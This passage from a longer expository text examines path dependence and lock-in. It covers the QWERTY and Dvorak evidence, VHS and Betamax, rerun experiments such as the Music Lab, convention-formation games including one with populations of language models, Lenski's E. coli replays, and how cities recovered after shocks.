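David explains this by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which its teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions then favoured QWERTY. The first was *technical interrelatedness*: a typewriter was useful only to an office that could hire someone who knew its keyboard. The second was *economies of scale*. Each QWERTY machine an office bought made QWERTY lessons more worthwhile, and each QWERTY typist made the machines more worthwhile, so the whole system became cheaper as it spread.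 The third was *quasi-irreversibility of investment*. Because typists could not easily unlearn a keyboard and manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

The argument that QWERTY won by accident depends on its link to touch typing. Popular histories credit an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, in which the touch typist Frank McGurrin, on a Remington, beat a rival who used a different keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that typists on other keyboards won other contests. Puffert notes that this does not answer David, who gave the contest only a modest role and relied mainly on typing schools. Liebowitz and Margolis also suggested that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that they did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Whether accident decided the early competition depends largely on how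 much of the teaching came from manufacturers rather than independent schools.

### The evidence for a better keyboard

David argued that competition had led the industry to "the wrong system". He cited the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

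Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the case in the magazine Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). After a long search through libraries, they had found a copy of the Navy report in the files of Dvorak International, an organisation with headquarters in a Vermont attic. The study compared two groups:

| | Retrained on Dvorak | Retrained on QWERTY |
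|---|---|---|
| Typists | 14 | 18 |
| Starting speed, words per minute | 32 | 29 |
| Reported gain | 75% | 28% |

The Dvorak group reached 56 words a minute after 83 hours of practice, but nobody knows how the Navy chose the typists in either group. The Dvorak typists had nearly average IQ scores and above-average dexterity but started out slow, so they had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. The report doesn't include these scores for the QWERTY group.

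The report also scored the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, because three QWERTY typists had started with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Without that averaging, the gain would have been around 15 words a minute instead of the reported 8, compared with 24 for Dvorak. Averaging the last four tests also reduced the QWERTY gain, by an amount they could not determine.

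Dvorak also had an interest in the result, since he owned the patent. Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboard himself, reported that Dvorak had run the Navy experiment. Strong's study, for the US General Services Administration in 1956, used 20 typists, too few to settle a difference of a few percent. According to Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Strong found the Dvorak typists less accurate and concluded that the government had no case for switching. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

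The better evidence suggests a difference of that size. In three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak was 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster than QWERTY. Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 percent from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics.

Suppose retraining takes 83 hours, as in the Navy study. A typist who then works 6.2 percent faster recovers the time after about 1,400 hours of typing, and one who works 2.3 percent faster needs about 3,700. At four hours a day, that is 350 to 925 working days, not ten. It is therefore reasonable for a skilled typist to stay with QWERTY.

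The calculation doesn't apply to beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. For this reason, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, drew the opposite lesson from the same three studies. In ordinary competition, a product that is even 2.3 percent better should gradually win, and if it doesn't, something must be preventing it. Beginners still have a reason to choose the keyboard most people use, because they will have to use other people's keyboards.

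*In the Church of Path Dependence* quotes another reply, by the economist Brad DeLong. He argues that if nobody knows which keyboard is better after more than a century, the market has failed to collect information it should have. But finding out is worthwhile only if the answer might justify a change, and a gain of a few percent may not. DeLong's argument may show that the market failed to learn which keyboard is better, but it doesn't show that the market chose the worse one.

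### Would a rerun produce QWERTY again?

In a 2011 paper, Kay presented his results as strong support for David and Arthur. By 2013 he had published much the same evidence under the title *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*.

Sholes's machine had 44 typebars in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to collide and jam. The keys did not sit in the same order as the bars, so letters far apart on the keyboard could be neighbours in the circle. With 26 letters among 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) that Sholes put letters next to each other in the circle only if they rarely occur together in English. He searched Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* for pairs of letters that would have been neighbours in the circle of an 1896 Remington. With QWERTY, the text contains 158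 such pairs, or one every 860 words. An alphabetical keyboard would have produced 9,649, and Dvorak's 5,099.

These counts show that QWERTY suited the early machine far better than the keyboard David presented as superior. They rule out the popular story that typists got an arbitrary or deliberately slow arrangement, but they do not show that QWERTY was inevitable. Galbraith and Kay say that other arrangements also avoided jams, and that some letters, such as V and J, could have changed places. They prefer QWERTY to ten such alternatives because it makes typists alternate hands more often, but they judged this from only 15 common letter combinations.

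QWERTY also outlived the problem it solved. Galbraith and Kay put the useful life of Sholes's principle at about 25 years, after which typewriters that printed in plain view replaced his design. These could still jam, but the position of the bars mattered less. David's theory predicts this pattern, in which a standard remains after its advantage fades. Vergne and Arthur both replied to Kay. Vergne titled his reply *QWERTY Is Dead; Long Live Path Dependence*, and Arthur wrote that the real question is "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes". Whether Sholes had good reasons in 1873 does not answer that question.

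Stephen Margolis proposed testing Kay's argument on other languages. Kay did so, and counted the few letter pairs that distinguish QWERTY from its European relatives in a novel from each country:

| Language of the novel | Risky pairs with QWERTY | Risky pairs with a variant | Keyboard the country adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3,375 | 3 (QZERTY) | QZERTY |
| French | 46 | 2 (AZERTY) | AZERTY |
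| German | 146 | 14 (QWERTZ) | QWERTZ |
| Spanish | 1,330 | 0 (AZERTY) | QWERTY |

The Italian, French and German results support Kay's view that designers adapted the keyboard to each language, but the Spanish result does not. The letters A and Z often occur together in Spanish and were neighbours on the QWERTY machine, so France already had a better arrangement. Spain and Latin America adopted QWERTY anyway. Kay tentatively suggests that Spanish-speaking markets looked too small to justify a special design and that American exporters dominated them. If so, QWERTY won there because it had succeeded elsewhere, even though it suited Spanish poorly, which is much closer to David's account than to Kay's title.

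Galbraith and Kay offer a newer argument against lock-in: anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, yet few people do. This is better evidence that the gain is small than that lock-in is absent, because people who switch without buying a new keyboard still have to relearn how to type, and schools and shared computers still use QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay also searched about 600 letters and documents from Sholes and his partner James Densmore and found only minor references to the keyboard. They interpret this as a sign that the two men were guarding a trade secret, but it would be equally natural if the keyboard had seemed unimportant to them.

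### VHS and Betamax

In 1990 Arthur used home video recorders as an example of positive feedback. The more people owned machines of one format, the more films rental shops stocked in that format. He added that if Sony's Betamax was technically better, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice. The research institute IIASA still describes Betamax as the better technology on a page about Arthur's work.

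The history that Liebowitz and Margolis compiled contradicts the claim that VHS won despite being worse than Betamax. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 with one-hour tapes, because it expected buyers to want a small cassette. JVC's rival format, VHS, used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA introduced its VHS machine in the summer of 1977, the machine could record for four hours, while Betamax could record for two. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Betamax's share of world sales had fallen to 12 percent by 1983. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two preferred the VHS picture, one preferred Betamax and one found no difference.

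VHS, which won the market, was at least as good as Betamax for most buyers. It also overcame Betamax's two-year head start, so the early lead had not locked the market in.

Chance and feedback may still have played a part. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues (1992), who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. The rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead, so it explains why Betamax eventually disappeared but not why it fell behind. Puffert adds that a Betamax tape was at first too short for an American football game, a temporary handicap that may have had lasting effects. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a permanent advantage, since for the same playing time its tape could run faster and give a better picture.

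Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that VHS can't have won by luck, because it won in the United States, Europe and Japan. This is weak evidence. Three fair coin tosses all come up the same way a quarter of the time, and these markets were not independent, since the same companies competed in all of them.

### Reactors and electric cars

Most nuclear power stations use *light-water* reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this design won because of the Cold War. The US government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear power quickly, and a version already existed for submarines. Engineers then learned more about light water from each plant they built, which made it the sensible choice for the next one. Cowan thought other designs might have become better with the same development.

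The case has a plausible chance event early on and a clear source of positive feedback. It is much harder to establish whether another reactor would have been better, because nobody developed the alternatives to the same extent. The early push also came from a government, so the example is weak evidence of what a free market would have chosen.

In a later model by Cowan, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is, but much of this benefit goes to later buyers. Private buyers therefore experiment too little, and a central planner could do better. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would, in principle, be third-degree path dependence.

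Liebowitz and Margolis are more critical of a similar claim about cars. Around 1900, American manufacturers made petrol, steam and electric cars. The claim is that electric cars might have become the better product much sooner if engineers had spent the following century improving batteries. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can prove or refute this, because it depends on what people would have learned from research they never did.

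Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen made the claim partly testable in *The Role of Energy Infrastructure in Shaping Early Adoption of Electric and Gasoline Cars* (2021). Using data on thousands of American car models, they estimated how local conditions, including access to electricity, affected whether manufacturers chose petrol or electric power. By changing these conditions in their model, they estimated that most producers would probably have chosen electric cars if electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier.

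This estimate contradicts Page's view that petrol would have won almost any rerun, but only for reruns with a very different electricity supply. Building the grid 15 years earlier is not a small event, so the study does not show that luck could have reversed the result under the actual conditions. It also assumes that the relationships in the data would have held in a market dominated by electric cars. Its strongest evidence is for the narrower claim that petrol did not win because of the cars' technical qualities alone.

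### Britain's coal wagons

British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert considers this a strong example of inefficiency, based on research by the historian Peter Scott. Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries and saved on road haulage, but Scott found that few coal users benefited.

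The railways would have received too little of the gain to justify replacing the wagons. Collieries owned many of them, and the law required railways to carry even obsolete wagons at fixed rates or compensate their owners. The savings would also have been small until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone. The change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines following the Second World War.

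Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a market stuck with a worse product that nobody could profitably replace. Puffert still hesitates to put it in the third degree, because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law sooner. Accident also played little part. The wagons and the rules that protected their owners were reasonable responses to mid-nineteenth-century conditions, and they persisted after those conditions changed.

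### Platforms in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can design one option to be better, so there is no dispute about which one is. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), where paid volunteers chose repeatedly between two platforms that became more valuable to each user as others joined. The groups did not stay stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a head start.

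The result shows that the benefit of using the same platform as other people is not always enough to keep them on a worse one. But Hossain and Morgan's subjects did not face the obstacles in David's account, because they had no typing skills to unlearn and could discover within minutes which platform paid more.

Group size also matters, because a few people trying the other option at once can tip a small group but hardly ever a large one. An experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) found a similar difference in a game where everyone's payoff depended on the least ambitious choice in the group. Pairs who kept playing together usually reached the best outcome, while groups of 14 to 16 fell to the worst.

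Small groups of well-informed buyers, such as railway companies, also exist outside the laboratory. By the 1870s, North American railways were widely using six gauges. Once demand for long-distance traffic grew, the companies cooperated and soon settled on one continental standard. Spain's railways kept their gauge, which differs from France's, when the estimated cost of conversion was $5 billion.

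## What happens when the same history is run again

Keyboards, video recorders and reactors each competed only once, so researchers still argue about how much chance affected the results. The direct test is to run the same history again. If identical starting conditions lead to different outcomes, those conditions did not determine which outcome occurred. Kondepudi's stirred beakers gave different outcomes from identical starts, but a market is harder to repeat than a crystallisation because each run needs hundreds of people who have never seen the products before.

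In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagine rerunning history for the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. If the book became a hit every time, that would strongly support fans who credit its qualities, but if it succeeded in only some runs, chance probably played a part.

An experiment that reruns the same history needs runs that start alike and cannot affect one another. It also needs a comparison group whose members choose among the same options without seeing anyone else's choices, because any two groups of several hundred people will choose a little differently even if nobody copies anybody. And it needs enough runs, since an outcome that occurs one time in ten will fail to appear in eight runs about 43 percent of the time.

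### Eight worlds and 48 songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) met these conditions with a website that offered free music. The experiment, usually called the Music Lab, drew 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for American teenagers. They could choose among 48 songs. The researchers had screened the bands to make sure hardly anybody knew them, and a college radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them.

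Each visitor saw a menu of band names and song titles, clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. The website randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors, about 1,400 people, to an independent group that saw only the names and titles. It assigned a tenth, about 700 people, to each of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and the visitors did not know that other worlds existed, so each world was a separate run.

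Salganik and his colleagues did this twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, with 7,192, they appeared in a single column with each world's most downloaded song at the top. The independent group saw the same layouts, with the songs in random order both times.

Participants could have talked to each other outside the website, allowing one world to influence another. To keep the worlds separate, the site used cookies to send returning visitors back to their own world. Salganik and colleagues also discarded data from anyone who had heard about a particular song from a friend, and anything a visitor did more than two hours after registering. Any influence they missed would have made the worlds more alike, so the differences they measured are, if anything, too small.

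They measured a song's success by its *market share*, its downloads divided by all downloads in the same world. They measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song has all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaged over the songs. A song with 6 percent of downloads in one world and 2 percent in another contributes 4 percentage points for that pair. To get a comparable figure without influence, they repeatedly split the independent group at random into two halves of about 700 people each.

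The inequality figures below come from Salganik and Watts. The unpredictability figures are the ones *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists for the original data.

| | Experiment 1 (random order) | Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
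| Average difference in a song's share, two independent halves | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average difference in a song's share, two worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 percent, so in the second experiment a song's share differed between two worlds by more than half the average. The independent halves also differed, but only by about as much as random sampling would produce in groups that make around a thousand downloads. In both experiments, worlds differed more than independent halves, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

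The evidence for a difference between the two experiments is stronger for inequality than for unpredictability. Every world in the second experiment was more unequal than the most unequal world in the first. Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher in the second experiment, but Salganik and Watts estimated that chance alone would produce so large a rise about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold.

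The counts affected what people listened to. In the first experiment, a visitor to one of the worlds had about a 20 percent chance of playing the song that was most popular at the time and about a 7 percent chance of playing one of average popularity. In the second, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

### How far quality decided the outcome

A song's share in the independent group measures its appeal without the influence of other visitors' choices. On average, songs with more appeal did better in the worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts wrote in the *New York Times* in 2007 that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in the independent group, but first in one world and 40th in another.

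Even complete knowledge of the audience's tastes would not have helped much in predicting the songs' shares in a world of the second experiment. Salganik and Watts calculate that someone who knew every song's share in the independent group would have a total error only 16 percent smaller than someone who guessed that all songs would do equally well.

Most of this disappears in averages, as it did for the crystals. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of an experiment, the averages from the first and second experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A songwriter could therefore learn a good deal about how much people liked a song from its average rank over eight worlds, but in the real world the song is released only once.

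Some early events had no lasting effect. In one world of the first experiment, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song, which made the shares nearly equal. Later visitors gradually undid this, and the world ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, well within the range of the other worlds. The seventh visitor gave almost all the songs the same boost, so no song gained a lead for the feedback to enlarge.

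Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more international and less often female, using two worlds and one independent group. Inequality in the worlds was about the same as before, but different songs were most popular. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds and now came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Success seems to have been somewhat more predictable, perhaps because these participants listened to an average of 7.2 songs instead of 3.5, so good songs were less likely to go unheard.

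Success in one audience barely predicted success in the other. Using a world from the third experiment to predict one from the second reduced the error by 2 percent compared with guessing, and the reverse prediction was 3 percent worse than guessing. Part of this is due to the two audiences' different tastes rather than path dependence. But the other audience's independent group was still a better predictor than its worlds were.

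### The feedback behind the results

Krumme and colleagues reproduced the Music Lab figures with a version of Pólya's urn. As Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, write it, the chance that the next listener picks a given song is proportional to

*v* × (*αA* + *D*).

Here *v* is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, *A* is the appeal of its title, *D* is its downloads so far, and *α* sets the weight of appeal relative to popularity. After hearing the song, the listener downloads it with a fixed probability *q*, which represents the song's quality. Each download adds 1 to *D*, which makes the next listener more likely to pick the same song.

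The term *αA* works like the balls in the urn at the start. The best fit was *α* = 900 for the first experiment and 200 for the second. Each world ended with around 1,000 downloads, so popularity only came to matter as much as appeal near the end of the first experiment, but outweighed it after about 200 downloads in the second. When Krumme and colleagues ran the second experiment's model on to 100,000 listens, the differences between independent groups almost vanished, as expected if they came from sampling error. The differences between the worlds fell only to 0.83 points.

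Sorting the list changes the kind of feedback. If songs appear in random order, differences in visibility average out, and each song's downloads grow at a rate proportional to its quality *q* times its current weight. This is linear feedback with unequal fitness. The highest-quality song eventually leads, though perhaps only after far more listeners than any real market has. In a sorted list, the leader also has the best position. If the top position attracts twice as many listeners as the second when the songs have equal counts, the leader keeps pulling away from the runner-up unless listeners who hear the runner-up are more than twice as likely to download it. A mediocre song can therefore stay in first place permanently.

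In the Music Lab data, download counts affected which songs people tried but not how likely they were to download a song they had tried. Krumme and colleagues concluded that visitors used the counts to judge which songs were worth hearing, and did not feel pressure to like popular songs.

### When the displayed counts are false

After a disturbance, the shares in a settled ranking may return to their earlier values or stay where the disturbance left them. Testing which happens requires disturbing the ranking. Salganik and Watts (2008) did this in *Leading the Herd Astray* with 12,207 new participants. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa, and watched what later visitors did.

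For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, so the market as a whole did not stay inverted. The inverted markets also had fewer downloads overall, presumably because the counts led listeners to songs they did not like.

Songs of middling quality therefore more or less stayed where a push left them, while the best songs tended to move back toward success. Arnout van de Rijt, in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, describes how this can happen. Even when many people follow the crowd, if enough others choose on merit, their choices raise the better option's count. The higher count draws in some of the followers, whose choices raise it further.

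The urn function shows how many independent choosers this takes. Suppose a share *s* of buyers always picks the better of two products, and everyone else follows the majority among three randomly chosen earlier buyers. If *x* is the better product's share, the probability that the next buyer picks it is

*f*(*x*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

When *s* is below one ninth, this function meets the diagonal at a low value of *x*, and the better product can get stuck there. With *s* = 5 percent, its market share can stay at about 6 percent. When *s* is above one ninth, the function lies above the diagonal until the better product is well in the lead, so the market corrects itself from any starting point. Social influence can therefore lock in a mistake or repair it, depending on how many people ignore that influence.

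### List position and social influence

The second Music Lab experiment both made the counts more noticeable and moved popular songs to the top of the page, where people look first. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, examined the effect of position alone. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look through 100 science stories and recommend the interesting ones. No one was shown how many recommendations a story had.

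A story at the top of the page received about five times as much attention as one lower down. When the researchers sorted stories by popularity, the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so users. They ran this version twice from the same start. Votes were equally unequal in both runs, but different stories got the most votes. Among the quarter of stories with the most appeal, a story's votes in one run had no statistically clear relation to its votes in the other. When the researchers instead put the most recently recommended story at the top, the results of two runs agreed much better.

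In this experiment, a recommendation moved a story up the page, where more people saw it and some of them recommended it. This positive feedback could not have come from users copying one another, because they had no information to copy.

Later, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, added vote counts and estimated that these affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position and content did. In the first Music Lab experiment, the worlds diverged even though every visitor saw the songs in a random order, so the main result was not an artefact of sorting. But much of the extra inequality and unpredictability in the second experiment probably came from the sorted list.

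Hogg and Lerman also disagree with Krumme and colleagues about how vote counts affect people's preferences. Users who saw the counts recommended 66 percent of the stories they opened, compared with 50 percent for users who did not. Hogg and Lerman take this as a sign that the counts changed what people liked. But users who saw the counts also opened fewer stories, and may have opened mainly the ones they already expected to like, which would raise the percentage without any change in taste.

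If sorting by popularity causes much of the trouble, a different sorting rule might reduce it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested this with ten science stories and 1,621 volunteers, divided into 16 worlds of about 100 people. Four worlds used each of four rules:

| Ordering of the stories | Popularity shown? | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
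|---|---|---|---|
| by recommendations | yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| by quality | yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| by quality | no | 27% | 0.45 |
| random | no | 19% | 0.35 |

Quality here means the fraction of people who recommended a story after opening it. When stories were sorted by recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality. In two worlds, the winner was the first story that anyone recommended. When stories were sorted by quality and popularity was shown, the winner in every world was one of the same two stories, which were similar in quality.

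Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that social influence does not by itself make a market unpredictable, and that much depends on how a website uses it. As they acknowledge, however, the website estimated quality by combining data from all 16 worlds, so every world that sorted by quality used the same order at any given moment. This seriously limits the result, because those worlds were not separate runs like the Music Lab's and part of their agreement was built in. A real website has only its own history to learn from, and its early estimates would be about as noisy as its popularity counts.

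Having few options also weakens the effect. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, describe a laboratory study by Antenore and colleagues that used only ten songs and found no effect of social influence. The participants had time to hear every song, so they did not need other people's choices to decide what to try.

Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with pictures of imaginary animals, which a computer had made by blending real species. 549 people voted across 16 worlds, and users could see the votes in half of them. Visible votes again increased inequality and unpredictability. They also changed what kind of animal won. Most worlds came to favour creatures with a head, eyes and a nose, but several worlds with visible votes favoured underwater creatures with none of these. The study had about half the planned number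 of participants. Users could also add new animals, so the worlds differed in which animals were available as well as in what people chose.

### Groups that have to agree

Unlike music listeners, people who need a shared convention cannot ignore each other. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli studied how such conventions arise. They showed pairs of online players a photograph of a face and asked each player to type a name for it. Players earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not, then moved on to another partner. They saw only their own partners' answers and did not know how many people were playing.

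In groups of 24 to 96 players where anyone could meet anyone, one name eventually took over the whole group, though nobody was trying to make that happen. When players met only the same few neighbours, different names became established in different parts of the group. This is unusually direct evidence that a convention can form without a leader or anyone seeing the whole group. But because players could type any name, the experiment gives little evidence of how likely a particular name was to win.

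Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Baronchelli then tried to overturn conventions that had already formed. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), 194 people in ten groups settled on a name before the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates converted hardly anyone when they made up less than about a quarter of the group, but won over most or all of the others when they made up a quarter or more.

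These confederates have the same effect as the buyers who choose on merit in the urn above. If the other players follow the majority of the last three names they have met, a committed minority must exceed one ninth of the group to overturn the convention. If they follow the majority of the last twelve, the calculated threshold is 24 percent, close to what the experiment found. Longer memories raise it further, toward one half. The threshold is therefore not always a quarter, and ten groups are too few to locate it exactly. The experiment does show that a minority well short of half can overturn a convention that individuals have no reason to abandon.

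In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming game with large language models. Groups of 24 to 200 copies of a model played in pairs, and each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds. The copies chose from a fixed list of options, such as letters of the alphabet, so the researchers could rerun the game many times and count how often each option won.

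The groups reached a shared convention, as the human groups had. With a list of ten letters, some won far more often than the roughly one run in ten expected if all were equally likely to win. This happened even when a single copy with no record of earlier rounds showed no preference among the letters. A bias can therefore arise from how players respond to a mismatch. If a copy switches slightly more readily from Q to M than from M to Q, its first choice is unaffected, but later rounds shift toward M.

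Several outcomes were possible in these games, but their odds were very unequal, as we would expect from the formula for bias against noise. Copies of one model share the same slight bias, which adds up across the group, whereas the biases of different people partly cancel out. A shared bias also has more effect in a larger group, just as a head start had more effect in a larger mixture of chiral molecules.

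### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

Gould's thought experiment of rewinding life and letting it run again has a small laboratory counterpart. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain and grew them in identical flasks. His laboratory moves a sample of each population to fresh medium every day and freezes some of the bacteria every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria remain alive, so researchers can restart any population from an earlier point.

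In all twelve flasks, the bacteria grew faster and their cells became larger. But the medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it, which none of the other eleven had done, and became several times denser.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (2008). The change might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or this population might have picked up earlier mutations that made the change possible. If the mutation was merely rare, replays from samples of every generation should be equally likely to produce it, but if earlier mutations mattered, only replays from later samples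 should.

The researchers restarted the population from many points in its frozen record. In the first set of 72 replays, four evolved the ability to use citrate, all from samples taken after generation 30,000. Larger sets produced more cases, but never from samples taken before generation 20,000, although they tested trillions of cells from the ancestor and the early generations. By about generation 20,000, the population had acquired something that made the ability to use citrate more likely to evolve.

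Scott Minnich and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2016. They grew ordinary *E. coli* under conditions that strongly favored citrate use and obtained 46 citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. Their result shows that an ordinary strain can evolve the ability, and that its rarity depends heavily on the conditions. It does not explain why, under Lenski's conditions, later samples produced citrate-using mutants and earlier ones did not.

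The contingency here has a different source than in the Music Lab. Natural selection does involve positive feedback, since a successful mutant leaves more descendants, which leave more in turn. But the same feedback operated in all twelve flasks, and it was not what kept the other populations from using citrate. They lacked mutations that one population happened to have accumulated. The order of events mattered even though no rival outcome gained a lead and shut the others out.

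### Cities and airports after a shock

Economists cannot restart a city from a frozen sample, so they look for *natural experiments*, in which an outside event disturbs a settled pattern for reasons unrelated to the pattern itself. If the old pattern returns, something was holding it in place, but if a new one lasts after the disturbance ends, more than one pattern must have been possible.

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by Donald Davis and David Weinstein, uses the bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether cities recover their relative sizes after a large shock. American aircraft attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of the buildings in them, though the damage varied widely and Kyoto was hardly touched. Most of the worst-hit cities regained their place in the size ranking within about 15 years, whereas they should have fallen permanently behind if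 city sizes were largely an accident that growth had locked in. Nagasaki had returned to its earlier growth trend by around 1960 and Hiroshima by the mid-1970s. Davis and Weinstein also found that Japan's population had favoured broadly the same regions for thousands of years, which suggests that harbours, rivers and flat land strongly influence where people live.

German air traffic, by contrast, did not return to its prewar pattern when the country was reunified in 1990. Berlin had the main airport before the war. After the division of Germany, West Berlin was an enclave inside the communist East, and the main hub developed at Frankfurt, where the American forces had their principal air base. It stayed there after reunification. In *History and Industry Location* (2011), Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf estimate that the two cities differ too little in their underlying advantages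 to explain why the hub stayed in Frankfurt. The cost of building a second hub is large compared with that difference, so an airline has no reason to move once one exists.

Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found an even older case in *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012). Many rivers in the eastern United States drop over rapids on their way to the coastal plain. Boats could not pass, so traders unloaded there and hauled their goods around the falls, a practice called portage. Towns grew up at these places, including Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia. Canals and railways made portage unnecessary in the nineteenth century, yet these sites are still more densely populated than similar places nearby. Bleakley and Lin see this as path dependence, in which people and businesses now come because others are already there.

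The three studies seem to disagree, but they examined different kinds of disturbance. The bombing greatly changed the state of the Japanese cities but not the rules by which they grew. Landowners still held their plots, roads still met in the same places, and survivors had relatives and employers to return to. No other site had grown to replace Hiroshima. The cities may have recovered because only one stable outcome existed, or because the bombing did not push them far enough to reach another. The Japanese evidence alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

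The division of Germany favored Frankfurt over Berlin as an air hub for more than 40 years. When reunification reversed this, Frankfurt already had the runways, connecting flights and airlines, and it remained the hub. This is hysteresis, as in the bacteria that stayed active after the TMG concentration fell, and it is much better evidence of two stable outcomes than a return to the earlier outcome could be. Towns also remained at the portage sites after the original advantage had permanently disappeared.

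Natural advantages also matter more in some of these cases than in others. A large city needs space, water and access to the sea, and few places in Japan have all three. An airport hub can go almost anywhere central, and river crossings are often much alike. The less the sites differ, the more easily an early lead can determine which one is selected.

More recent work on Hiroshima weakens the case that a city's recovery proves only one outcome was possible. Kohei Takeda and Atsushi Yamagishi, in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024), studied neighbourhoods within the city and found that the destroyed centre regained its former density within about five years. In their model, the centre recovers mostly because people and businesses attract one another, but the model also has an equilibrium in which the centre never recovers. If the model is right, survivors returned to the old centre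 partly because they expected others to, and a different shared expectation could have moved the centre elsewhere.

Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch's *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018) examines something close to a rerun. The Romans built towns in both Britain and Gaul, now France, and placed many of them to suit an army that moved by road. When the western empire collapsed, town life nearly ended in Britain but survived in much of France. Medieval French towns mostly grew on or near the Roman sites, and so for centuries had poorer access to water. In Britain, almost nothing was left to keep towns on the old sites, and many more of them appeared in new places with access to the sea or a navigable river, which had by then become the cheaper way to move goods. The two countries were never identical, so the comparison is looser than one between two worlds of the Music Lab.

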